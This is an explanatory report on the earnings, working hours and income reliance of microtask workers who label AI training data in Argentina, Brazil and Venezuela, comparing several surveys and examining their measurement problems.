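# Pay, hours and complaints of microtask workers who label data for AI in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela

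## What microtask data work is and how its pay and hours are measured

Data work means producing, labelling or checking the data that companies and researchers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of it comes as microtasks, which are small online jobs such as marking the cars in one photograph or reading one sentence aloud. Each usually pays a few cents. Workers find microtasks on websites called platforms, such as Microworkers, Clickworker, Appen and Remotasks. Platforms pass on tasks from clients (the companies or researchers who order and pay for the work) and handle the workers' pay. People in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela do this work from home, largely for clients in richer countries.

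Almost all platforms require workers to sign up as self-employed contractors. *Microwork in Brazil* (Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, 2023) classes microtask work as informal, meaning paid work outside labour contracts, tax and social insurance. No contract fixes the hours and no payroll office records what a worker earns across several sites, so researchers have to reconstruct pay and hours.

### One photograph, from client to worker and back

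In a hypothetical example, a company that develops driver-assistance software needs a box drawn around every pedestrian in 10,000 street photographs. It uploads the photographs and instructions to a platform and offers 3 cents per photograph. It can limit the task to certain countries, or to workers whose past work has nearly always been accepted by clients. A worker in Argentina finds the task in a list, perhaps takes an unpaid qualification test, and starts drawing boxes.

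Other workers get the same photograph. *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018), a report for the International Labour Organization (ILO), describes how the platform CrowdFlower, now part of Appen, gave each item to three people by default and compared their answers automatically. But if two workers miss a pedestrian and the third draws the box correctly, the software marks the third as wrong.

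The client or the platform then accepts the work, and the worker is paid 3 cents, or rejects it, and the worker gets nothing for the finished task. This is piecework, meaning that workers are paid per accepted task, however long it takes. An empty road takes five seconds to label and a crowded crossing takes two minutes, but both pay 3 cents.

If three workers label each photograph, the client owes 9 cents per photograph plus the platform's fee, which is usually a percentage of the workers' pay. With a 20% fee, the whole batch costs $1,080, of which workers receive $900. Prices depend heavily on the kind of labelling. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) estimate in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* that a client pays one or two cents to have an image sorted into a category, under ten cents to have boxes drawn on it, and a few dollars to have every pixel assigned to an object.

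How much a worker can buy depends on transfer fees and exchange rates as well as on dollar earnings. Workers often have to withdraw their platform balance through a payment service that charges for the transfer. In a currency crisis, the dollar can also have both an official exchange rate and an unofficial one, called the parallel rate, which can be far higher. If a bank gives 100 pesos for a dollar and an informal money changer gives 200, $50 of platform earnings comes to either 5,000 or 10,000 pesos.

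### What the work is for, and what else gets counted with it

Based on research in France, Tubaro and colleagues divide microtask work for AI into three types: preparation, verification and impersonation. In preparation, workers make or label the examples from which a system learns, for instance by drawing boxes or recording themselves asking a voice assistant about the weather. In verification, workers check the output of a system already in use. One interviewee spent six months listening to recordings of a voice assistant's users and correcting the assistant's transcripts. In impersonation, people do the work of software that has failed on a hard case or has not been built. A former intern at a French start-up that advertised automated luxury travel recommendations told the researchers that the company passed all the work to people in Madagascar.

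These functions overlap, since a corrected mistake can become a new training example. Workers often cannot tell which function their task serves. One worker had to circle tomatoes in pictures of salads and could not work out why. Workers asked what share of their income comes from AI would therefore often be guessing. Berg and colleagues asked workers to describe up to five typical tasks, and the researchers then sorted the tasks.

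Microtask work differs from skilled freelancing, but statistics often combine them. On a site such as Upwork, a client chooses one identified designer or programmer for a whole project, whereas microtasks go to a large and mostly anonymous crowd. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) point out in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* that World Bank research and the Online Labour Index, a measure of the remote freelancing market, cover the region extensively but do not separate the two. Income figures from such sources therefore mix programmers' fees with the much smaller payments that data labellers receive.

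Some companies hire employees to label data. Earlier research looked at an organisation in Argentina that recruits disadvantaged people, gives them office space and directly manages their work for foreign clients. The tasks may be identical to those on a platform, but unlike piecework pay, a wage covers the time employees spend waiting for the next batch.

Paid liking and following is the hardest activity to separate from data work. Click farms pay people to like posts, follow profiles or open fake accounts so that somebody looks popular. Strictly, this is not data work, because the client is not trying to build or run an AI system. Tubaro and colleagues use a broader definition in their Latin American study and include it because likes also help to train search and recommendation algorithms. Paid likes do help to train them, but so do the likes that ordinary users give for free.

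The bigger measurement problem is that the same people and websites do both data labelling and click-farm work. Viana Braz and colleagues identified at least 54 microwork platforms in Brazil and sorted them into data annotation, market research, click farms, small freelance jobs and usability testing. Many workers were active in more than one category. Microworkers, for example, offers both labelling and liking tasks. A worker's total income from that site may include both, and the total alone isn't enough to work out how much came from each.

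### An hourly rate for work that pays by the piece

Effective hourly earnings are the pay a worker receives divided by all the time the work took:

**effective hourly earnings = pay / (paid time + unpaid time)**

Paid time is the time a worker spends on accepted tasks. Unpaid time is the time a worker spends looking for tasks, taking qualification tests or doing work that is rejected.

The worker with the street photographs, for example, searches for tasks for 20 minutes, then draws boxes for an hour and earns $2, which at 3 cents each means about 67 accepted photographs. She makes $2.00 an hour if only the hour of tasks is counted, but $1.50 if the search time is included. If the client rejects a tenth of her photographs, her pay falls to $1.80 and her hourly rate over the full 80 minutes falls to $1.35, because the time she spent on the rejected ones still counts.

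Researchers define unpaid time differently, so hourly rates that include it may not be comparable across studies. A VoxEU column about the ILO survey includes the time workers spend vetting clients in online forums. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) includes time spent on tasks that workers start and then abandon.

Studies measure hours either by asking workers to remember them or by using a log. Memory is unreliable when people work in short stretches between other activities. In the 2017 ILO survey, about 2% of the sample reported doing more platform work per week than the 168 hours in a week. Berg and colleagues removed those answers and capped the rest at 125 hours.

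Logs avoid this and bring troubles of their own. Hara and colleagues used a browser extension that recorded when workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's microtask platform, accepted and submitted each task. Simply adding up those intervals goes wrong in two ways:

- A worker may reserve five tasks at once and do them one after another. Their intervals overlap, the same minutes count several times, and the hourly rate comes out too low.
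- The gap between submitting one task and accepting the next drops out, so the rate comes out too high.

They addressed this by grouping tasks into sessions. In one version, a gap of less than a minute counts as working time and a longer gap ends the session. This works for short pauses between similar tasks, but it entirely excludes an unbroken 20-minute search from working time, so the calculated pay of the worker with the photographs is again $2.00 an hour.

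The extension also collected data only from volunteers. It showed workers what tasks paid per hour, so its users probably cared more than most workers about avoiding low-paying tasks. Only 29.6% of its task records showed whether the client had accepted or rejected the work.

### Averages, medians and reliance

Average and median pay can differ widely. If nine workers earn $20 in a month and a tenth earns $820, the average is $100, although none of them earned that amount. The median, the middle amount when earnings are ranked from lowest to highest, is $20. Earnings from data work can easily be this uneven because many people try a few tasks and leave, while a few work all day.

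Multiplying the average pay by the number of workers gives the group's total earnings, but a median is also needed to show what a typical worker earns. When researchers publish only an average and mention that a few people earn most of the money, the typical worker probably earns less than that average, but readers can't calculate how much less.

Average hourly pay also depends on how it is calculated. If one worker earns $90 in 10 hours and another earns $30 in 30 hours, their combined pay divided by their combined hours is $3 an hour. The average of their two hourly rates ($9 and $1) is $5. Both figures are correct, but the $5 average counts each worker equally, regardless of hours worked. Dividing a published average income by published average hours gives the same kind of figure as the $3 average.

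Researchers also ask workers whether data work is their main source of income. This measures reliance on the work rather than the amount earned, so someone with no other job who makes $30 a month can truthfully answer yes.

### Why nobody has a representative sample

To describe a population from a sample, statisticians need a list from which to draw people at random, but Berg and colleagues state that no such list exists for online platform workers. National labour surveys concentrate on a person's main job, and this work is often a sideline. Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli (2020), in *Counting 'micro-workers'*, add that the earnings are often too small to reach tax thresholds and that some people do not think of the tasks as labour.

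Platforms publish how many accounts they have, and a large total helps them attract clients. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?*, listed 351 online labour platforms, including freelancing sites, but the number of account holders who had ever worked was observable for only 7 of them. They estimated that there were 163 million registered profiles worldwide, of which about 19 million had ever obtained work. The number of active accounts also differs from the number of people, because one person may work on several platforms and be counted several times, while several relatives or friends may share one login and be counted once. Kässi and colleagues corrected for both using surveys that they describe as unrepresentative.

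Counts of a platform's workers can differ widely. The French platform Foule Factory advertised 50,000 workers, while web traffic data suggested about 7,000 people a month. In their French count, Tubaro and colleagues also tried a method that ecologists use to count animals. They posted a questionnaire twice, received 505 and then 492 valid answers, and found that 89 people had answered both times. If every worker were equally likely to answer, the total would be 505 × 492 / 89, or about 2,800. But people who take every task on offer answer both times, which lowers the estimate.

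Researchers in this field usually reach workers by posting a questionnaire as a paid task on the platform. The three-country questionnaire, a main source on earnings in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, was distributed this way. This method ensures that respondents use the platform, but it over-represents the busiest workers and leaves out those who have given up or whose accounts the platform has closed. Such a sample will therefore tend to overstate monthly income, working time and reliance on the platform compared with all account holders. The direction of the error in hourly pay is unclear, since heavy users may work faster or may be the people who accept badly paid tasks.

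Entry rules can bias the sample further. On Mechanical Turk, Berg and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 500 completed tasks and an acceptance rate of 95% or more. On the other platforms in 2017, they admitted workers whom the platform rated as "quality workers". Such rules keep out careless respondents, but they also exclude people with many rejections, who presumably have the most to say about rejections.

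Paying people to answer a survey also attracts hasty and repeated answers. The ILO team included questions with an obvious right answer and looked for people who had responded twice. In 2017 it removed 995 of 3,345 participants, including 46% of those on Microworkers, for failing these checks or not finishing the questionnaire. Cleaning the data also changed the regional mix of the sample, because the team removed 36% of participants in Latin America and the Caribbean but 18% in Northern America.

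Percentages from a survey of this kind describe only the people who answered. Researchers can still compare countries if they post the same questions in the same way and similar workers respond in each, though it is hard to check whether the workers are similar. Other kinds of evidence have different gaps, and some cover what questionnaires miss.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures well | What it misses |
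|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Age, education, other jobs, main income; differences between groups who answered the same questions | People who have left or seldom log in; exact hours; anything the researchers did not ask |
| Interviews | How workers find tasks, get their money and deal with rejection; reasons behind a complaint | How common any of this is |
| Platform records and task logs | Payments and time stamps, without reliance on memory | Work on other platforms, other income, searching outside the log, workers' opinions |
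| Reports by journalists | Particular events, documents and company replies; sudden changes | Ordinary cases, since striking ones make the news |
| Workers' own published accounts | Daily routine and grievances in workers' own terms | Workers who do not write or organise; independent checks on the sums |

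## The three-country questionnaire on earnings, hours and reliance on the income

The fullest comparison of data workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela comes from one questionnaire with more than 100 questions about family, education, jobs, income and work on platforms. Tubaro and colleagues published the results in 2025, after 220 people in Argentina, 477 in Brazil and 214 in Venezuela had answered it.

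### Who answered, and when

The team ran two studies with almost the same questions, one in Spanish for Argentina, Venezuela and the rest of Spanish-speaking Latin America, and one in Portuguese for Brazil.

Longo, Fernández Massi and colleagues (2024), in *Hacer changas, cobrar en dólares* ("Doing odd jobs, getting paid in dollars"), analyse the Argentine answers and describe the Spanish-language fieldwork in detail. After a pilot in October 2020, the researchers posted the questionnaire as a paid task on Microworkers in December. They asked the platform to open it to about 10,000 workers across the countries who had done at least one task in the previous six months. By January 14, 2021, they had the number of Latin American answers they wanted. They read every answer before paying for it and let people complete unsatisfactory answers instead of rejecting them.

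The pandemic was keeping many people at home that winter, which could have made data work look more popular than it normally was. To check, the team sent a follow-up questionnaire to the earlier Microworkers respondents in spring 2022 and received 286 answers. Between March and June, it also posted the original questionnaire on Clickworker, a German platform. Turnover on Microworkers was high, though lower in Venezuela and especially in Argentina. Tubaro and colleagues conclude that lockdowns had pushed people towards platforms across the region in 2021, and that by 2022 only the bad economies of Argentina and Venezuela still did so.

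The Spanish-language study ended with 1,675 responses to the main questionnaire from Latin America and 62 interviews, 15 of them with workers in Argentina and 22 in Venezuela. Ten of the Argentine interviews took place in October and November 2023.

In Brazil, the researchers first observed 24 WhatsApp and Facebook groups for data workers in 2020 and 2021, according to *Fabricar os dados* ("Manufacturing the data") (Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, 2024). They interviewed 15 members of these groups, and in January 2023 they posted the translated questionnaire on Microworkers.

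The three samples also differ in year and platform. The Brazilians answered two years after the first Argentines and Venezuelans. They all came from Microworkers, while the published figures for the other two countries pool Microworkers with Clickworker. Part of any gap between Brazil and the other two countries may therefore come from the year or the platform. Small gaps mean little in any case, since even a random sample of 220 people has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points.

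### The answers side by side

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Fewer than 10 tasks a month | 66% | 81% | 36% |
| 10 to 20 tasks a month | 15% | 8% | 13% |
| More than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Uses the money for necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Uses it for savings | 55% | 34% | 24% |
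| Uses it for extras | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Has not earned enough to use | 15% | 28% | 5% |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Under 35 | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Salaried employee elsewhere | 31% | 29% | 19% |
| Unemployed apart from data work | 13% | 21% | 14% |

Venezuelans earned the least on average and relied on the money the most. In the rest of the Spanish-language sample, reliance on the income was much closer to Argentina's level than to Venezuela's. Longo and colleagues report that data work was the main income of 40% of respondents in Colombia, 33% in Mexico and 32% in Peru. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also gives the 75% figure for Venezuela, but it uses the same answers, so it is not independent confirmation.

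The task counts are the least reliable figures in the table. The category "More than 20" covers both someone who labelled 21 images in a month and someone who labelled 2,000. The Brazilian task counts also conflict with the reported hours. Respondents there averaged 15.5 hours a week of paid platform work, or about 67 hours a month, yet 81% reported fewer than ten tasks. Even ten tasks in 67 hours would average nearly seven hours each, which is too long for a microtask.

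People probably understood the questions about tasks and hours differently. Some may have counted a batch of 500 images as one task, or counted only tasks on Microworkers while reporting hours for every platform they used. Of the 477 Brazilians, 342 had worked on other platforms, and some of those platforms, such as Appen, also run longer projects that pay by the hour. A few very busy people cannot explain the mismatch, because if the 81% did no paid work, the other 19% would have to average about 82 hours a week to bring the overall average to 15.5. Whatever the reason, the task counts are a poor guide to how much people worked.

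It is unclear what the Brazilian figure for main income measures. Tubaro and colleagues present 34% as the share whose primary income is data work. In *Microwork in Brazil*, Viana Braz and colleagues give what is evidently the same figure, 33.5%, both as the share with no other paid work and as the share with no other source of income. These definitions are not equivalent, since a student who lives on a grant and labels images has no other paid work, but data work may not be her main income. The comparison with Venezuela still holds because the gap is more than 40 percentage points, but the comparison between Brazil and Argentina doesn't tell us much.

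### Argentina: a supplement in dollars

Inflation in Argentina was reducing the value of wages paid in pesos, and real wages fell by 19.3% between December 2020 and 2023, according to Tubaro and colleagues. In September 2019 the government had again limited how many dollars people could buy at the official exchange rate, and the gap between the official and parallel rates widened. In 2022 a dollar bought on average 98% more pesos at the parallel rate than at the official one, and 136% more in July. People paid in dollars by foreign clients could get roughly twice as many pesos for them by avoiding the banks.

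Longo and colleagues report that the platform Microworkers charged 10% to process a payment and paid out only once a worker had between $5 and $20, depending on the payment method. Workers could then move the money to a local bank, but they had to issue an invoice and received pesos at the official exchange rate. Most instead used virtual wallets or private money changers, who charged 6% to 9%.

Average monthly earnings of $83 fall to about $75 after the platform's fee and to $68 to $70 after the money changer's. At the average exchange-rate gap in 2022, the bank route would have yielded only as many pesos as $38 did on the parallel market. A worker who did not know how to use the informal route therefore lost close to half the value of their work.

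Even at the better rate, data workers earned little compared with local wages. Tubaro and colleagues put the average wage of registered employees in 2022 at $614 a month and the legal minimum wage at $174, both converted at the parallel rate. The average data worker earned $83 a month, which was 14% of the average wage and 48% of the minimum.

The typical worker earned much less than that. Tubaro and colleagues publish no medians, but Longo and colleagues do for Argentina. Respondents there earned an average of $247.90 over the three months before the questionnaire, which gives the figure of $83 a month. The median was $52.50, or $17.50 a month, a tenth of the minimum wage. About a third of respondents had earned close to nothing, many of them newcomers who had not yet reached the minimum for a withdrawal. Earnings were similarly skewed across the region, with a median of about $22 a month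 and an average of $73 in the full Spanish-language sample.

Venezuela's average earnings are lower than Argentina's, but Tubaro and colleagues found fewer Venezuelans with no earnings. The typical Venezuelan may well have earned more than the typical Argentine, but only the medians would show whether this is true.

Most Argentine respondents had other means of support. About half had a job or a business outside the platforms. Only 7% of salaried employees called data work their main income, compared with 28% of the self-employed, 40% of students and 48% of the unemployed. Even among the unemployed, about half used data work to supplement other support, such as benefits or help from family.

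The supply of tasks also limited earnings. Longo and colleagues report that a worker could usually finish all the available tasks within a couple of hours and then had to look on other platforms. One interviewee, a young woman who sold cleaning products, lost most of her usual opportunities in the pandemic and spent whole days on tasks. Using Microworkers, Picoworkers and Airtm, she made perhaps $200 a month, which she described as a basic wage in Argentina. It was possible to live on data work, but earning more than the minimum wage took whole days on several platforms.

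People used the money in ways consistent with supplementary income. More than half saved it, often in dollars or cryptocurrency to protect it from inflation. A server administrator said he could live without this income but could not save without it. Others never converted their dollars and spent them through PayPal on goods from China or on holiday flats.

The evidence that people joined to earn dollars is weaker. The questionnaire asked for the three main reasons for doing microtasks, and 87% of Argentines included needing money. But Argentina's answers did not differ significantly from those of the whole region, and none of the listed reasons was about foreign currency. The explanation therefore depends mostly on the interviews, the high rate of saving and the timing of the currency crisis. It is a good explanation, but a direct question would have tested it better.

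### Brazil: underemployed people and mothers

Brazil had no comparable currency crisis, so people with decent jobs were less drawn to earning in dollars. But a great many Brazilians lacked decent jobs. Tubaro and colleagues count 9.4 million unemployed people and report that 39% of the 97.8 million people in the workforce worked informally. The rate of informal work had fallen from 55% to 41% between 2003 and 2014. A 2017 labour reform then made it easier for companies to hire people as independent contractors while directing them like employees.

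In *Microwork in Brazil*, Viana Braz and colleagues report that 38.8% of the Brazilian respondents were unemployed, had no occupation or worked informally. Of those with formal jobs, 40.5% worked part-time. Two thirds of all respondents said they needed to earn some minimum amount on platforms to pay their bills, about twice the share who relied on platforms alone. Asking only about main income therefore misses many people for whom a small sum still matters. In the previous year, 46% had gone without some medical treatment because they could not afford it.

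Data work, like delivery and driving for apps, is open to people whom the formal labour market has failed, but workers can do it at home. Tubaro and colleagues say this is why it reaches mothers. Nearly two thirds of the women in the sample were parents or legal guardians, compared with 45% of the men. Women were also more likely to depend solely on platforms for income (38.7% against 24.1%) and to depend on a partner to support the household (62% against 40%).

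Viana Braz and colleagues report in *Fabricar os dados* that women spent 13 hours 48 minutes a week on housework and care, and men 8 hours 37 minutes. Tubaro and colleagues describe this difference as women spending "almost 40% more time", but women spent 60% more time than men. Almost 40% is how much less time men spent than women.

Some other Brazilian numbers also change from one publication to another:

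- **Degrees.** The share of respondents with a university degree is 43% in the 2025 comparison and 49.5% in *Fabricar os dados*.
- **Salaried work.** The comparison gives 29% as the share of salaried employees, but also reports that over 55% of men and 41% of women are salaried, which would make about 46% overall. The figures fit together if the higher ones leave out students, the unemployed and people with no occupation.
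- **Where people live.** Tubaro and colleagues place slightly over half of the respondents in cities such as São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Belo Horizonte. The earlier report gives almost the same share for the three *states* that contain those cities, so fewer people probably face big-city living costs.

The most important discrepancy is over whose income the survey measured. The average monthly income from all sources was $359, which Tubaro and colleagues call household income but both earlier publications call the workers' own. If it is the workers' own, the $112 from platforms made up almost a third of what the average respondent lived on. If it is the household's, the respondents were considerably poorer than the figure suggests, because about 60% lived with a partner and many had children, so several people had to share it. The comparison with the general population's average of $524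 would then also be between a household's income and, apparently, one person's. The figure seems more likely to be the workers' own income, since the same researchers had described it that way twice before.

### Were Brazilian earnings low because of the rate or the hours?

Monthly income can be low because hourly pay is low or because there are few paid hours. The Brazilian figures make it possible to roughly separate these two causes.

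Respondents earned $112 a month for 15.5 hours a week. At about 4.33 weeks a month, that is 67 hours, or $1.67 an hour. *Microwork in Brazil*, by Viana Braz and colleagues, gives the average hourly rate as $1.80. It does not explain how this was calculated, but it may be the average of workers' individual rates.

The average income of $358.84 equals 1.41 Brazilian minimum wages, according to the same report, which puts the minimum wage at about $254 a month. The same calculation in reais gives R$1,323, close to the legal minimum of R$1,320 from May 2023. Brazil's standard full-time week is 44 hours, or about 191 hours a month, so the minimum wage comes to $1.33 an hour.

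Microtasks thus paid about 25% more per paid hour than the minimum wage. Respondents still earned only 44% of the monthly minimum, because they had 35% of a full-time worker's paid hours. At $1.67 an hour, full-time work would have paid about $318 a month, well over the minimum. By this test, the shortage of paid hours reduced monthly income more than the hourly rate did.

The 15.5 hours leave out unpaid time, though, and four unpaid hours a week would be enough to lower effective hourly earnings to the minimum wage. Minimum-wage employees also get paid holidays and social insurance, which platforms do not provide.

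The published results do not show how many more hours respondents would have accepted, so it is also uncertain how much of the shortage of hours was a shortage of tasks. Some respondents had jobs or children and may not have wanted more work, but others clearly did. Most logged in at least once a day to look for new work, and 31.9% worked on platforms seven days a week. On average, respondents said they had expected to earn $320.98 in the previous month, almost three times what they received. At $1.67 an hour, earning that much would take 192 hours, almost exactly a full-time month. Many people seem to have hoped for something like a full-time income and found part-time work.

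Even with more tasks, $1.67 an hour would have been much too low for a comfortable life in São Paulo. Tubaro and colleagues cite an estimate of $1,038 a month for a single person's living expenses in Brazil's largest cities. Earning that would take about 620 hours, or more than 20 hours a day. Even the general population's average income of $524 a month would take a 72-hour week. The rate was above the minimum wage, but the minimum wage covered only about a quarter of the estimated living expenses.

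Tubaro and colleagues note that both earnings and hours in Brazil were very unevenly spread, so a typical respondent probably worked fewer hours and earned less than these averages.

### Why Brazilian women earned slightly more than men

Women in the Brazilian sample earned slightly more from platforms than men, although they had more housework and fewer formal jobs. Viana Braz and colleagues offer two explanations in *Microwork in Brazil*: women visited the platforms more often, and they worked at hours when tasks paid better.

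The answers about working habits support the first of these. A larger share of women than men looked for new tasks at least once a day (67.9% against 55.8%). Women tended to log in for short stretches during the day, while men more often worked a longer session after their main job. When good tasks disappear quickly, someone who checks often will get more of them.

The idea about better-paying hours is plausible but less well supported, because the researchers publish no pay rates by time of day. Over half of the women usually worked between 2 and 6 p.m., while the largest group of men worked between 6 and 10 p.m. In January, 2 to 6 p.m. in São Paulo is noon to 4 p.m. in New York, so the women's hours overlapped with the working day of American clients.

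A simpler possible explanation, which the report mentions near its end, is that women worked more hours. The publications don't give earnings or hours separately for women and men, so nobody can calculate from them whether women earned more per hour.

In a survey reported in *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), 51% of women checked for new work more than once a day, against 38% of men. Women earned slightly less than men over three months ($49 against $54) but also worked slightly fewer hours a week (11.5 against 12.7), so both earned about 33 cents an hour. Frequent checking did not raise women's hourly pay above men's, and the whole difference in earnings came from hours. The same could be true in Brazil, in the opposite direction.

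In 2023 the researchers called the Brazilian result a major novelty, but a year later, in *Fabricar os dados*, they described it as consistent with research by the ILO.

### Venezuela: subsistence on half an average wage

Venezuela's economy collapsed in the mid-2010s under falling oil prices, political instability and sanctions. Annual inflation was about 600% in 2021 and still over 300% in 2022. Local jobs paid so little that many people took up platform work full time. Juana Torres, a member of the research team, writes in the Global Labour Column (2024) that large app companies such as Uber and Rappi do not operate in Venezuela, so people there lack an alternative that people in neighbouring countries have.

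Three quarters of Venezuelan respondents called data work their main income, and 68% spent it on necessities. Nearly two thirds had university degrees, often in engineering or computing. Tubaro and colleagues therefore describe a virtual brain drain, in which skilled people stay in the country but do simple tasks for foreign clients.

Tubaro and colleagues also state that even the smallest tasks compared favourably with local wages, but they put the average local wage at $138 a month, about twice the $70 that respondents earned. Both statements can be true because the $138 is a late figure for a relatively well-paid group.

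The Venezuelan wage figure comes from the Observatorio Venezolano de Finanzas, a research body that surveys employers. The news site Monitoreamos reports that the observatory's average for December 2022 was $139, covering private commerce and services in the Caracas area. The questionnaire's first Venezuelan answers came two years earlier, when wages were much lower. Diario de Los Andes (2022) gives the observatory's average for December 2021 as $89.10, up 71.4% since January, which implies about $52 in January 2021.

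| Date | Average private pay in Caracas commerce and services | $70 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 (Microworkers answers) | about $52 | 135% |
| December 2021 | $89 | 79% |
| First half of 2022 (Clickworker answers) | $117 | 60% |
| December 2022 | $139 | 50% |

When the team posted the questionnaire on Microworkers, $70 a month was more than the $52 that the average private employee earned. The $52 may be a little low, since El Venezolano (2022) reports that the lowest-paid private workers already made about $50 by the end of March 2021. By the time the team turned to Clickworker, $70 was no longer more than the average private wage. The $70 is an average across respondents from both platforms, so it cannot show whether platform earnings had also risen.

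Public employees in Venezuela earned far less than private employees throughout. In the first half of 2022, private pay was 3.7 times public pay, according to the Observatorio Venezolano de Finanzas, which works out at about $32 a month for a public employee. Data work paid more than twice that on average. Torres puts the legal minimum wage at less than $4 a month by 2023. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) reports that a single set of selfies for a face-recognition dataset paid $3 to $5.

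Other tasks paid far less. Tubaro and colleagues heard that some Venezuelans solved captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. Someone who solved one every ten seconds would make 18 to 54 cents an hour. If employees worked 40 hours a week, the average private-sector wage of $138 a month in Caracas at the end of 2022 came to about 80 cents an hour, a public employee's $32 to 18 cents, and the minimum wage to just over 2 cents. Solving captchas could therefore pay as much as a public job or more, but less than the average private job in Caracas.

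The researchers publish no average hours for Venezuela, so it is impossible to tell whether data work in general paid better per hour than a private job. The average private employee earned 80 cents an hour in late 2022. At that rate, earning $70 a month takes about 20 hours a week, so data workers who earned $70 in less time were paid better per hour than that employee. Torres describes people who spent more than 12 to 15 hours a day, seven days a week, on platforms, including time spent waiting for tasks. Someone working those hours for $70 a month would earn less than 20 cents an hour.

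Dollars also largely kept their value until workers had to convert them, while pay in bolívares lost value before workers could spend it. These comparisons leave out this advantage, which probably shrank because private employers were increasingly paying in dollars by early 2022.

Even when this work was a respondent's main source of income, the pay went toward subsistence but was not enough to cover it. Torres cites a price of $493.53 for the basic basket of food in 2023, and $70 would buy about a seventh of it. Most respondents must have shared costs with relatives, had other small incomes or gone without things they needed.

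Banca y Negocios' *Remuneración en bolívares de los trabajadores cayó 1,4%* (2025) reports that private-sector pay in Venezuelan commerce and services had been recovering for three years before it fell in early 2025. Unless platform earnings also rose, a Venezuelan who could get a private-sector job probably has less reason to prefer data work than in January 2021.

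## Other surveys of online platform workers in the region

Three other surveys found low pay among online workers in Latin America, as Tubaro and colleagues did with their three-country questionnaire. But respondents also valued the work. Many liked working from home, and in one Brazilian survey most did not want a formal job.

### Who answered

Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, surveyed 100 people in 16 countries who worked on the microtask platform Toloka. Of these, 36 were from Venezuela and 24 from Brazil. The survey had 73 questions about careers, tasks, households and money, some using agreement scales and others open-ended. It was available in Spanish and English but not Portuguese, so Brazilians had to answer in a foreign language. All respondents knew English and owned a computer, which the researchers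 take as signs that most were middle-class. The team submitted its manuscript in July 2023, so the answers date from then or earlier.

The ILO ran a much larger regional survey between December 2023 and March 2024, with 1,153 respondents in 21 countries. It covered all web-based platform work, including programming and graphic design. The researchers posted the questionnaire on freelancing sites such as Workana and Upwork and on microtask platforms including Mechanical Turk, Clickworker and Microworkers. The most detailed results are in *Mujeres en la economía de plataformas* (2026) ("Women in the platform economy"), which the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), an intergovernmental body, published with the ILO and UN Women.

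SEGIB's country shares imply about 398 respondents in Brazil, 95 in Argentina and only 28 in Venezuela. The ILO (2025) reports that 8% of respondents were migrants, nearly half of them from Venezuela, so the survey probably reached more Venezuelan migrants than people living in Venezuela.

A notice on the freelancing site PeoplePerHour, titled *ILO Survey of Digital Platform Work in Latin America*, appears to have recruited for this survey. It invited "freelancers from all fields" and offered $7 for a 30-minute questionnaire, or $14 an hour. That rate could attract people who would not label images for 3 cents each. The wording on the microtask platforms may have been different.

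The third survey covers only Brazil. Bridi and Zanoni (2024), in *Plataformas digitales de microtrabajo en Brasil* ("Digital microwork platforms in Brazil"), analyse the answers of 99 microtask workers from a 2021–22 survey of 492 platform workers of all kinds. The research team looked for respondents in Facebook and WhatsApp groups and searched LinkedIn for people in Brazil who listed a platform as their current company. Just over half of the microtask workers named Appen or TELUS (formerly Lionbridge) as their most important platform. Most were single (71%) and had no children (78%), whereas the Brazilian part of the three-country questionnaire included many mothers.

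| | Williams and colleagues | ILO | Bridi and Zanoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 100 | 1,153 | 99 |
| Kind of work | Microtasks on Toloka | Freelancing and microtasks | Microtasks and longer data projects |
| Pay | Under $10 a day on average | Median of $2.57 an hour | 74% under two minimum wages a month |
| Working time | 90% worked on Toloka once or twice a week | Median of 16 hours a week for women, 25 for men | 77% worked up to four hours a day |
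| Platform work is the main income | No figure | About 48% | 52% |

### Freelancers earned more than microtask workers

The ILO's median of $2.57 an hour includes programmers and translators, so it is not a rate for data work. The average was $5.48, more than twice the median, so a minority earned far more than the rest. SEGIB reports that 27.1% of respondents made less than $1 an hour and about a quarter made more than $5. It does not state whether they counted unpaid time in their hours.

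SEGIB gives separate pay figures for microtask workers and freelancers only for women. Women who used only microtask platforms earned a median of $20 a week, compared with $50 for women who used only freelancing sites. The microtask workers earned less per hour and worked fewer hours.

The ILO survey's median of $20 a week for women doing microtasks would come to about $87 a month if every week were alike. That seems to be about four times the median in the Spanish-language sample of the three-country questionnaire, which was only about $22 a month. The questionnaire's averages were closer to $87 ($83 in Argentina, for example), but averages are not directly comparable with a median. The ILO survey was later and covered other countries and platforms, which could account for part of the gap. The way people reported their income may also matter, because the Argentines in the earlier study gave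 their earnings over three months, including weeks with no work, while someone asked for weekly income may think of a week when they had work.

Across all kinds of platform work, women earned a median of $35.20 a week and men $58.30. Women therefore earned 40% less, not the 67.4% less stated in SEGIB's text. They also worked fewer hours, though nearly all of them (95.6%) wanted more platform work. About half of these women gave a shortage of work as the main reason they did not do more, while 14.9% cited pay. A shortage of work seems to have limited income, as it did for many of the Brazilians and Argentines in the three-country questionnaire.

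Williams and colleagues report average pay of less than $10 a day on Toloka but give no hourly rate. Most respondents worked there once or twice a week, for most of the day. If the $10 refers to a day of work, two days a week would bring in less than $87 a month, and an eight-hour day would pay less than $1.25 an hour.

### A second reading of pay and reliance in Brazil

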